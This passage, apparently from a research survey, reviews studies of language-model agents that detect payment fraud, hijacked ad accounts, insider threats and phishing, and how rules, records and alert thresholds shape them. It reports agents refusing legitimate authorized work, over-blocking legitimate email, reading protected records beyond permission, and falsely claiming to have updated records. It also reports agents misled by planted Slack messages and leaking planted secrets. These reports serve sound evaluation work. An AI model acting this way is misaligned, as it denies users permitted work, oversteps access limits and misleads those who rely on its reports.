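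Blaming the wrong person would affect the accounts-payable agent's decision to pay less than its decision about what to do next. If the finance manager's account were compromised in the same way, any of the ten models would have grounds to hold a request from the strange session. But a model that blamed the manager might report them to the security team, when the company should phone them and reset their password.

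These results come from one simulated company and, in effect, two guilty employees. The models also had a lot of help connecting related records. One field marked sign-ins that followed a phone call, and another gave the number of minutes between them. A real company's phone system and sign-in log probably wouldn't label that connection. All ten models pieced together Jax's file theft too, but its last step carried the date of the first, so they didn't have to work out which records belonged together.

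### Hijacked advertising accounts at Meta

*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, provides better evidence because it used real accounts. Thieves take over businesses' advertising accounts and use the businesses' good reputations to run fraudulent ads. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash investigated such accounts by following a checklist written with experts. It could use 31 tools to look up things like the age of a website or who had created an ad. It returned a verdict and a report that rated each checklist item as suspicious, normal or inconclusive.

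They then kept the agent's evidence but used separate software to make the decision. This software, trained on experts' verdicts on other accounts, used the structured report to decide whether a thief had taken over the account.

Experts had judged 397 hard cases, 60 of which were compromised. The main comparison uses a subset that human reviewers had also examined, which includes 50 compromised accounts. Palma and colleagues give the size of this subset as 397 too, but the scores reported for it are consistent with a total of about 314.

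| Who decides | Recall, all 397 | Precision, all 397 | Recall, subset | Precision, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 91.7% | 24.8% | 92.0% | 25.0% |
| Learned rules, using the agent's evidence | 60.0% | 40.0% | 66.0% | 44.6% |
| Human reviewers | not given | not given | 52.0% | 51.0% |

In the subset, the agent flagged 184 accounts and was wrong about 138 of them. Its instructions were to assume an account was not compromised unless it found clear, strong evidence. Flagging every account would have given a precision of about 16%, so the agent's 25% was a modest improvement. The learned rules removed 97 of the false alarms but missed another 13 hijacked accounts.

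The rules scored 0.435 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, an overall measure on which guessing scores 0 and perfect verdicts score 1. The agent scored 0.295, which was lower by a statistically significant margin. The human reviewers, who were trained but weren't experts, scored 0.422, too close to the rules' score to say which was better. On all 397 accounts, the rules' lead over the agent was smaller, at 0.376 to 0.304.

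The agent seemed to do much better on another set of 975 accounts, where its precision was 80.9%. But that set came from the general history of reviews rather than the hard cases, and about 70% of its accounts were compromised.

### How the rules stage works

The software learns rules from accounts that experts have already judged:

1. Pick a compromised account that no existing rule covers.
2. List the facts in the agent's report on it.
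3. Build a rule from those facts, adding one condition at a time and choosing the condition with the highest gain.
4. Set aside the compromised accounts that the rule covers, and repeat with the rest.

The gain from adding a condition is

gain = t · (log₂ q(after) − log₂ q(before))

Here q is the share of accounts fitting the rule that are compromised, and t is the number of compromised accounts that still fit after the software adds a condition. Suppose 40 compromised and 120 legitimate accounts fit the rule "ads changed language". Adding "has run no earlier ads" leaves 20 compromised and 10 legitimate accounts, for a gain of 20 × (log₂(2/3) − log₂(1/4)) = 28.3. Adding "links to a new website" leaves 35 and 100, for a gain of 1.8. The software would add the first condition, even though the rule would then miss half of the compromised accounts it caught before.

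One rule in the study flags accounts with a medium risk score, a change of language or target country, and no earlier ads. It flagged a hijacked account that a human reviewer had cleared. The reviewer had found the established business and its old website reassuring.

A second layer handles borderline cases. For each rule and each fact, it estimates how often compromised and legitimate accounts show that sign, then combines the estimates into a probability, treating the signs as independent. To avoid estimates of zero, it adds one to each count and two to each total. If none of 50 compromised accounts showed a sign, the estimate would be 1/52.

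A third layer checks for contradictions, such as when the agent blames a thief but a rule matches a legitimate business. Letting this layer overturn verdicts in either direction did not change the results, but passing the contradictions to the second layer as extra evidence helped slightly. On all 397 accounts, the first layer alone scored 0.374, almost the same as the full system. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.372, so the choice of learning method seems to matter little.

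It is less clear that separating evidence from the verdict caused the improvement. The rules were derived from expert verdicts on similar accounts, while the agent was given only written guidance, so some of the improvement may have come from those verdicts. Palma and colleagues also didn't test whether the agent would do better if it reviewed its own answer or took a majority vote over several attempts.

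### Why harmless changes looked like theft

Of the agent's 138 false alarms in the subset, 109 involved a legitimate account whose ads had changed in content, language or target country. The agent gave too much weight to the change itself. A French business that expands into Brazil suddenly runs Portuguese ads for new customers, but a thief who has taken over the business's account might do the same.

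The learned rules reduced these 109 false alarms to 32, but harmless changes still caused most of the rules' 41 mistakes. The rules could use other facts, such as whether the account had advertised before, but these don't show who decided to make the change. The same problem arises when a supplier's bank details change.

The agent also mistook ten dishonest owners for victims of theft, the reverse of the mistake about Chris. The rules produced this error four times. Meta needs to tell these cases apart because it returns a stolen account to its owner but penalizes an owner who breaks Meta's policies.

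Another attempt to separate evidence from verdicts had weaker results. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) used one model to rate groups of ten events from the simulated CERT logs on 17 risks, such as the use of USB drives, and a second model to judge each group from the ratings alone. This gave an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.31 when a single model judged individual events. But 46% of the groups were malicious, so flagging every group would have scored 0.63. On a second dataset, the verdicts were no better than chance.

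### When the model has to find the evidence

Meta's agent had a checklist and a tool for each question. An agent with fewer instructions has to decide what to look for, and being able to search the logs makes a large difference. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four models an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", plus a short summary of network activity. Each model tried 100 times, and none identified the attack behind the alert. When the models could first choose log searches and summarize the results, they identified it in 81% to 100% of attempts.

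All of those attempts concerned the same attack, which left 286 failed logins in the records. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time, but it also called the harmless case "uncertain" every time. An agent that judged payment requests this way would never pay one on its own, whether it was fraudulent or legitimate.

Agents did worse on a wider range of alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of logs from a test network and had agents investigate 1,247 alerts, including 225 from attacks. It tested five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning, and agents missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts with each one.

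The agents often treated an empty search as a reason to dismiss an alert. When searches found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. If the accounts-payable agent misspells a supplier's name, it will find no complaints about that supplier.

Asking a model to check its own work made its decisions worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, usually without finding any new evidence. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it in a separate conversation, and a third, the judge, decides between them and can order more searches. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. This system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

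The sample makes that figure less impressive, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. A company could write that filter only with hindsight, but nearly all the attack alerts shared an obvious feature, which makes the ordinary agents' misses look worse.

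Strong models do much better when a test includes the evidence they need. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 96 of 100 network alerts, and GPT-5 correctly classified 34 of 35 in another set.

Even a model that is good at dismissing false alarms may dismiss too many attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) let a model dismiss alerts in a simulation of a large technology company. The model dismissed about 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. In a later version, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. The model then dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulations, and four attacks in three new simulations.

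### Models trained on logs

The models described so far worked from instructions alone, which researchers call zero-shot use. Models can also be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. In *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small models from 7–8% to between 89.9% and 97.0%. Before fine-tuning, the models flagged far too many normal sessions. The best model, Phi-4-mini, also identified 97.0% of the suspicious sessions, which matters because accuracy alone is weak evidence of detection when most sessions are normal.

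Fine-tuning can also use normal records alone. The model learns to predict the text of ordinary working days, and a day's score measures how badly the model predicts it, much like the surprise score for a single request. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that such scores partly reflected who the worker was. Each day's text included details of the person's job and personality, and some people's details were harder to predict.

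When Angdembay counted only the lines about behaviour, the chance that the score ranked a day when an insider misbehaved above one of the same person's normal days rose from 68% to 85%. CERT's employees were simulated, but a company could make the same correction with real ones.

Angdembay also tested explanations that point to patterns inside the model. Removing five patterns that were especially active on days of misconduct made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on those days than on normal ones, so an analyst would be wrong to treat these patterns as signs of theft. Written reasons need similar caution, because Sonnet cited the evidence in Chris's favour but ignored it.

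Evidence from real companies is scarce. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu in which several models vote on each log entry. Votes from models with better past results count more, and models below a minimum score don't vote. The system reduced manual log review by about 90%, but Li and colleagues don't report how many real threats it missed in use, so the reduction doesn't show how well it detects them.

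Some models also fail to give a usable answer. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 20B followed the required format in only five of 20 borderline cases, though it judged all five correctly. An agent needs a rule for handling a payment when the model doesn't return a valid verdict.

### Dividing the work for a payment request

Language models are more reliable at collecting and connecting evidence than at deciding what it proves. Security analysts already tend to divide the work this way. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts, who mostly asked for help interpreting technical records and made the decisions themselves.

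When a manager asks to change a supplier's bank details, the model could answer a fixed set of questions and cite a record for each answer. Has this manager dealt with this supplier before? Did the supplier send a letter or open a ticket? Did the manager's account sign in from a new device today while the usual device was still active? "No record found" should be a separate answer from "no", so that an empty search isn't treated as evidence that the request is safe. Ordinary software can then use the answers to decide whether to hold the request.

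A fixed set of answers matters because software has to read them. When Flynt gave Claude Haiku 4.5 looser instructions that didn't list the behaviours by name, the model made up 23 behaviour names. The scoring program recognized none of them, although the verdict score didn't change.

The invented company couldn't learn its decision rules the way Meta did, at least not at first. Even if it discovered every impersonation, it would need 200 working days to collect 50 examples. Until then, staff would have to write the rules.

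The agent's slowness limits how often it can investigate. A review at Meta took almost three minutes on average, compared with about 0.02 seconds for the rules stage. Most of that time went to waiting for one tool after another. A three-minute delay hardly matters for a change of bank details, but it would annoy an employee who only wants to know whether an invoice has been paid.

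## Giving an agent the organization's rules, roles and history

The models in the previous section reviewed records of what people had done. The accounts-payable agent has to judge a request it receives while trying to carry it out. Its language model contains a lot of information about companies in general, but nothing about this company's approval rules or which manager deals with which supplier. The company can supply that information in any combination of five ways.

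| Method | What the agent gets when asked to change bank details | Main advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A written rule, such as "phone the supplier first" | Staff can read the rule and change it at once | The model leans too heavily on one rule, or misses one among many |
| Retrieved history | The manager's recent requests, added to the text the model reads | The model can explain why a request is odd | Familiar names and friendly exchanges make the model too trusting |
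| Lookup tools | Access to supplier records, approvals and tickets | The facts are current and specific to the request | The agent doesn't look, opens records it shouldn't, or believes the wrong one |
| Fine-tuning | A model trained on the company's rules or past decisions | The model needn't read a long policy each time | The model does badly on unfamiliar cases and needs retraining when rules change |
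| Separate scoring service | A surprise score, or an order to hold the request | Employee records stay out of the model's text | The score leaves out context that would explain the request |

This knowledge includes rules about what should happen and a baseline of what usually happens. Researchers have tested the rules much more thoroughly than the baseline.

### How much the instructions matter

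Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models on a benchmark called PhishNChips. Each model decided whether to follow or block the links in the same 2,000 emails under ten different sets of standing instructions, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Half of the emails were legitimate, and half were phishing, with real malicious links in text written by a language model.

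Six of the ten sets gave the model a general attitude. These are the averages across all 11 models for four of them:

| Instructions | Phishing missed | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal description of the task | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first, but it also blocked about 83% of legitimate email. It missed 97% of phishing emails when told to put efficiency first.

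Litvak then tried a specific rule, checking whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With it, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate email. That was one of the best results in the benchmark, though the same false-positive rate would still hold up 190 requests a day at the invented company.

### Why the favoured signal looked so clean

The rule worked well because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains. Mismatches are more common in ordinary company email, since people often send each other links to Google Docs and Zoom. When Litvak wrote 100 more legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89. If a fifth of a company's legitimate email had mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini would block about 17% of all the company's legitimate email.

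Attackers can also make the domains match by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the sender's address and the fake page. The test included 73 phishing emails of this kind. With the matching rule, the models caught an average of 43.1% of them, compared with 84.6% of other phishing emails. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 98.7% to 30.1%.

With minimal instructions, the models had caught 81.2% of the emails with matching domains, so the rule made them worse at catching them. Litvak examined 281 explanations the models gave for accepting such emails, and 98% cited the matching domains. In one, Grok identified a strange web address but accepted the email because the address "does not override domain consistency".

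The accounts-payable agent could make the same mistake. Suppose nearly every genuine change of bank details in the company's history came with a ticket from the supplier. A rule to trust changes that come with tickets would perform very well when tested on that history, but it would fail if a thief opened a ticket. A learned baseline has the same weakness, because it also treats whatever distinguished normal requests in the past as evidence that a new request is normal.

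### Narrow rules and capable models

Litvak also argues that narrow instructions can harm models that already detect phishing well, because the models then treat the favoured signal as the only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest loss, with its recall falling 19 percentage points, from an average of 94.6% under the six general sets of instructions to 75.4% under the matching rule. But the rule also cut the share of legitimate email that Haiku blocked from an average of 81.2% to about 3%, a trade most companies would accept.

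Another set of instructions kept the matching rule but let the model block an email if something else looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the phishing emails with matching domains and blocked 8.2% of legitimate email. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked 51.9% of legitimate email. A company therefore has to test its instructions on the model it will use, and again whenever it changes models.

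Even with these instructions, the models sometimes lacked the facts to judge an email. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established", although it had no way to look up the domain's age. The models also had no record of whom the recipient worked with. Rewording the instructions can't supply either fact, but a lookup tool or a baseline could.

### General advice and long rulebooks

Standing instructions can also contain general security training. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes SCAM, a test in which eight models carried out 30 office tasks with hidden threats. In one published scenario, an outside partner asks for login credentials and the user trusts the partner without checking.

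Without special instructions, the models' average safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%. After 1Password added about 1,200 words of general advice, the scores ranged from 95% to 99%. Serious failures, such as leaking a password, fell from 287 to 10 across all runs.

Part of the improvement came from checking earlier. Without the advice, Claude Opus 4.6 typed a real password into a fake login page before warning the user that the page was probably fake. With the advice, which included examining a web address before opening it, Opus flagged the link while summarizing the inbox.

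1Password, which sells a password manager, wrote both the advice and the test. Meller gives no false-alarm rate, so some of the gain may have come from making the models treat everything as suspicious, as Litvak's security-first instructions did. The advice did not describe any particular organization, so the test shows the value of general caution, not of knowing what is normal at one company.

Several of a company's rules may apply to one request. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for 30 imaginary organizations on such requests, and nine models made errors on 33.1% of them. An agent could apply a rule about bank details correctly on its own and still misapply it when the same message also involves a rule about urgent payments.

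### Looking up the deciding fact

An agent can follow every instruction it has and still break a rule because it hasn't seen the relevant record. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and have the user's approval, but violate company policy because of a fact that isn't in the text the model reads. Lookup tools let the agent find such facts, but only if it knows to look for them.

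DeputyBench, the benchmark by Zhao and Lin that pairs identical requests in two versions of a company, tests this directly. The two best models passed almost the same share of tasks, but they failed in opposite ways:

| | GPT 6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, all 100 tasks | 59.8% | 59.3% |
| Passed, 42 tasks that restrict which records the agent may read | 72.2% | 10.3% |
| Passed, the other 58 tasks | 50.9% | 94.8% |
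| Only violation was reading protected records (unauthorized version) | 5.7% | 34.3% |
| Explicitly refused legitimate work (authorized version) | 31.8% | 7.3% |

Neon often opened a protected record before it had finished checking whether the policy allowed it to, but it then refused the forbidden action every time. It would have passed 92.7% of the tasks if premature reading didn't count as a failure, so a company worried mainly about stolen payments can expect much better performance than Neon's overall score implies. But if an agent has access to HR files, reading a record may itself be harmful.

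Astra was more careful about what it read but failed far more often at legitimate work. In most of those failures, it never opened the record showing that the request was authorized.

Across all 11 model configurations, premature reading accounted for 78.3% of violations. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen the evidence it needed. These shares depend on the mix of tasks, because premature reading is possible only in tasks that restrict reading. Still, the results suggest that the stronger models are better at applying a rule than at working out which rule they need to check.

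### Naming the checks

Zhao and Lin tested that idea on 24 new tasks, which they finalized before running any model. Half of the tasks restricted what the agent could read. In one condition, they added a checklist of about 60 words that named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, without indicating whether those conditions held.

| Model | Passed without checklist | Passed with checklist |
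|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |

These figures cover the 12 tasks with restricted records. On the other 12, every model passed every time without help.

All four models improved, but the experiment was small. Only Doubao's gain across all 24 tasks remained statistically significant after Zhao and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons. They also wrote the checklists for particular tasks, knowing which checks mattered, and didn't test a general instruction to check authorization first.

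This limitation matters less for the accounts-payable agent because requests to change bank details recur, so the company could write one checklist for all of them. It can't write a checklist for a request nobody has anticipated. A baseline might be useful for such a request, because it could at least show that the request doesn't resemble the company's usual work.

### Which record to believe

An agent that can search several systems may find records that disagree. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated companies with working copies of products such as Salesforce, Slack and the customer-support system Zendesk. Each model attempted each of 41 tasks three times. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, such as a false claim that the agent had updated a record.

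In one task, a user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but planted Slack messages said it had been reopened. Agents believed the messages in 47 of 57 runs. The mistake is easier to understand because the user had pointed them to Slack. But in one run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 noted that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved and reported it as open anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct status in all three of its runs, and in one it noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

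A thief who controlled the finance manager's account could exploit this by posting in Slack that the supplier had confirmed its new bank details, then asking the agent to make the change. An agent that searched Slack would find apparent support for the request and might become more confident than one that hadn't searched.

In another task, which is even closer to the manager's message, a user says that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning but that nobody has recorded the approval yet. The company's handbook requires a recorded approval, so the agent should not confirm the refund, however plausible the story is.

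The agent shouldn't simply ignore Slack, because Slack messages can be accurate. In another task, a Slack message and an internal note say that the company now shares a certain risk score with customers, and the correct response is to share it. The company has to specify which source is authoritative for each kind of fact. For example, it might choose the supplier database for bank details and the staff directory for job titles. *PiMRef* (2025) takes this approach to phishing by checking a sender's claimed identity against a knowledge base.

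### Showing the agent past behaviour

Retrieving past records is the most direct way to show a model what is normal. Before the agent answers the finance manager, software could find the manager's last 20 requests and add them to the model's prompt.

An agent given an organization's history may respond to the wrong parts of it. *RelLedger* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents deciding whether to report an event to others in an organization. The study changed only the history of past interactions and kept the event, the evidence and the message the same. Claude sent the same factual notice 62 percentage points more often when the history showed conflict than when it was friendly. A payments agent with this tendency might report an odd request from a rude manager but not one from a friendly manager.

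Familiar names can also make an agent too trusting. In eight test cases from *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when its workspace identified colleagues by name, but only 19 when the workspace identified them by job title.

A baseline built from past requests also includes the organization's bad habits. If staff skipped the phone call for half of last year's bank changes, the baseline would treat skipping it as normal. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, found a similar problem with agents that remember past tasks. When the written policy had gaps, existing memory methods almost never led to the right action, because they treated the policy as correct and reinforced the agents' mistakes. When the agent instead revised its memory using corrections from tests before deployment, it closed up to 82% of the gap between its performance and a human-level standard.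 Someone has to supply those corrections, because a log of past requests doesn't contain them.

### Training the knowledge into the model

Fine-tuning can save an agent from rereading a long policy for every request. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) found that training one model on its policy documents worked better than giving it the full text each time.

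The drawback is that a fine-tuned model may do much worse on cases unlike its training data. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested whether models would refuse database questions that a user's role didn't permit. They tried putting the permissions in the instructions, having a second model call check each query against them, and fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores for refusals by one small model, Mistral-7B:

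| Method | Kind of database used in training | Different kind of database |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions in the instructions | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Separate check of each query | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning performed best on the familiar kind of database but did clearly worse than the separate check on the other kind. All three methods did worse with longer policies. In a comparison that used GPT-4o-mini for the separate check, the check's F1 score fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

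*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) trained models on the permissions of an imaginary company with 20 roles. The best reached about 90% accuracy on one set of requests but still granted 18% to 19% of the requests they should have refused. Both studies used small models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But ordinary database permissions already enforce such rules exactly, so a company has little reason to rely on a model's memory of them.

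Fine-tuning on employees' requests would also make the baseline harder to maintain. When an employee leaves or changes jobs, the company can update a running count in seconds, but it can't easily find and remove what a model has learned about one person.

### Keeping the judgment outside the agent

A separate check like the one in Klisura and colleagues' experiment has also worked for longer tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a second agent that read the conversation and the policy, then told the first agent how to correct its mistakes. With three models, the share of airline customer-service tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts the policy into a map of required steps so that the checker can tell the agent which step comes next.

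These checkers enforce a written procedure. A scoring service would instead return something like the surprise score, which the company could give to the model as advice or use in ordinary software that puts payments on hold.

If the company gives the score to the model, for example by warning it that a request scored 14 bits, the effect could depend heavily on which model it is. When Litvak let models override the matching rule, the share of legitimate email they blocked rose by 2.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. If software decides to hold a payment instead, neither an overconfident model nor a persuasive impostor can cancel the hold.

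### The missing comparison

The obvious way to test whether a baseline helps is to give the same agent the same requests with and without it. Searches of recent research preprints found no experiment that does this.

The closest study, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used language models to simulate Enron employees. Some accounts were compromised, and attackers used them to send phishing emails to colleagues. The recipients knew their own roles and past correspondence, and their instructions included a warning about phishing.

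| Attacker's account and target | Recipients' AUC |
|---|---|
| Any account, writing to a random colleague | 0.812 |
| Any account, writing to its most frequent contact | 0.734 |
| A manager, writing to a direct report | 0.563 |
| A manager's manager, writing to an indirect report | 0.463 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so recipients with both role information and history did slightly worse than chance against the last kind of attack. This is discouraging, because a baseline should help most with compromised accounts. But every recipient had a history, so the simulation can't show whether they would have done worse without one. They also had to draw their own conclusions from old emails, whereas a scoring service would have rated how unusual each message was.

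The evidence for explicit rules is much better. Litvak's matching rule and Zhao and Lin's checklists produced large gains on the tasks they suited. But in DeputyBench, some record always settled whether the request was authorized. Rules can't expose a thief who uses the finance manager's account for something the manager is allowed to do, unless they require confirmation from outside the account. Nobody seems to have measured how much a baseline would add.

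A suitable experiment would run the same agent on the same requests under three conditions:

1. *Rules only.* The agent has the company's instructions, checklists and lookup tools.
2. *Rules and the right baseline.* The agent also gets a summary of how the requester usually behaves.
3. *Rules and the wrong baseline.* The summary describes a different employee with the same job.

The third condition uses the wrong baseline because any mention of unusual behaviour might make an agent more suspicious. If the wrong baseline helped as much as the right one, the benefit would come from the mention itself or from knowing what the job usually involves, and the company could stop collecting each employee's history.

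The requests would have to include both staged impersonations sent from genuine accounts and honest requests that look strange, such as the manager's message from the airport. The fairest comparison would be recall at the same false-positive rate. With 200 staged impersonations, each recall figure would have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. That would be enough to detect a gain as large as those from the checklists, but the test could miss a small one.

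## Setting the alert threshold and acting on a flag

Somebody has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the agent interrupts anyone, whether the agent relies on a surprise score or on a model's answers to fixed questions. A lower threshold catches more impostors but also delays more honest employees. Because impostors are rare, the honest employees delayed can outnumber the impostors caught by more than a hundred to one.

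### Why most flags are false

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision for any base rate:

precision = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

Here b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all requests that are flagged impersonations, and the denominator is the share that the agent flags for any reason.

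Suppose impersonation at the invented company is twice as common as in the first example, at one request in 10,000. The agent catches 90% of impersonations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. With 5,000 requests a day, it raises on average 0.45 true flags and 50 false ones, so its precision is 0.45 / 50.45, or 0.9%. The person who checks the flags would find a real impersonation about once every two working days, after about 110 false alarms.

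*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of these records would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Recall made much less difference, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-positive rate reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

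At the invented company, too, perfect recall would raise the agent's precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm every two days. The narrow email detectors had a lower rate than that, but only when false alarms were counted as a share of all the mail a company received.

The company can also raise precision by scoring fewer requests with the same detector. Suppose it scores only the 100 most consequential requests a day, such as changes of bank details and first payments to new recipients, and these include all the impersonations. The agent still raises 0.45 true flags a day but only about one false flag, so precision rises to 31%.

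That figure assumes the error rates stay the same, which is optimistic. Requests to change bank details are probably less regular than questions about invoices, so the agent may wrongly flag more of them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, precision would be 8%. The agent would also miss an impostor who only wanted a list of suppliers, because it wouldn't score that request.

### What false alarms do to the people who check them

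Security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' systems for attacks, have long dealt with low precision. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. One person found a real threat in about one of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

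The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, and Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of those false positives to what analysts call benign triggers, which are alarms that correctly match a suspicious pattern produced by legitimate activity. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alarm because the same words are a database command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts couldn't turn the alarm off, since a real attack would look the same.

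The finance manager's message from the airport would be a benign trigger too. The message is unusual, so even a more accurate baseline would flag it unless that baseline included the trip. Security teams often lack this kind of information. One interviewee's team investigated a lot of strange network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them or the networking team, who sat next to them.

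Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking false alarms all day can cause burnout and eventually desensitization. They describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection tool spotted the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, but have no direct evidence of why nobody acted.

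Interviews with 21 people, most of them recruited with their managers' help, can't show how quickly attention declines as false alarms increase. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. The findings may differ partly because some analysts don't count benign triggers as false positives. But Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) still describe the number of false alarms as overwhelming.

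Axelsson had expected people to start ignoring alarms if too many were false. No one had tested this in computer security when he wrote, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. He also repeated the old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

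The person who sets the threshold may not be the one who has to deal with the alarms it produces. Some interviewees worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, and one said most analysts there were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer. A firm that sells payment agents has a similar incentive, because its customers would blame it for a missed fraud, while their own staff would deal with the false alarms.

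### Whether language models reduce the load

A language model could investigate each flag and pass only the serious ones to a person. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. One decides what kind of investigation an alert needs, others query the company's systems, and another weighs the evidence and writes a report. If any investigation finds grounds for action, the system escalates the alert.

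CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action on records of real investigations, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. But CORTEX was slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert instead of 45.

Wei and colleagues report that CORTEX cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they oddly say they computed that rate on the alerts the system judged not to need action. Read literally, this means that one in seven dismissed alerts did need action, which would be alarming. If they meant the usual false-positive rate, CORTEX would reduce the invented company's 50 false flags a day to about seven. They didn't measure how much work CORTEX saved analysts. Four of the seven researchers work for a security company.

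Tsegai and colleagues' three-agent system has clearer results. It sent 18.4% of the test's alerts to analysts, close to the 18% that came from attacks. The totals imply that it escalated only 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, and about 95% of its escalations were correct.

Precision would be lower at the invented company, where only 0.9% of the initial flags are real. With the same error rates, the system would reduce the 50 false flags a day to 0.6 and keep nearly all of the true ones, for a precision of about 43%. At 11 cents per alert, this would cost under $6 a day.

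Those error rates probably wouldn't carry over to payment requests. Three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the test, so the system mostly processed the same few harmless events. It could also search computer logs, but no log at the invented company records whether a supplier really changed banks. Tsegai and colleagues say that some events remain ambiguous without information such as account roles and approved changes, and they leave the effect on analysts' work to future research. A poorly chosen model could even increase analysts' workload, as Llama 3.3 70B did in Flynt's simulation.

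### When a check is worth its cost

Low precision matters less if checking is cheap. A check is worth making when

p · L > c

where p is the probability that the request is fraudulent, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the check. If a fraudulent change of bank details would lose $50,000 and a phone call costs $20 in staff time, calling pays whenever p is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

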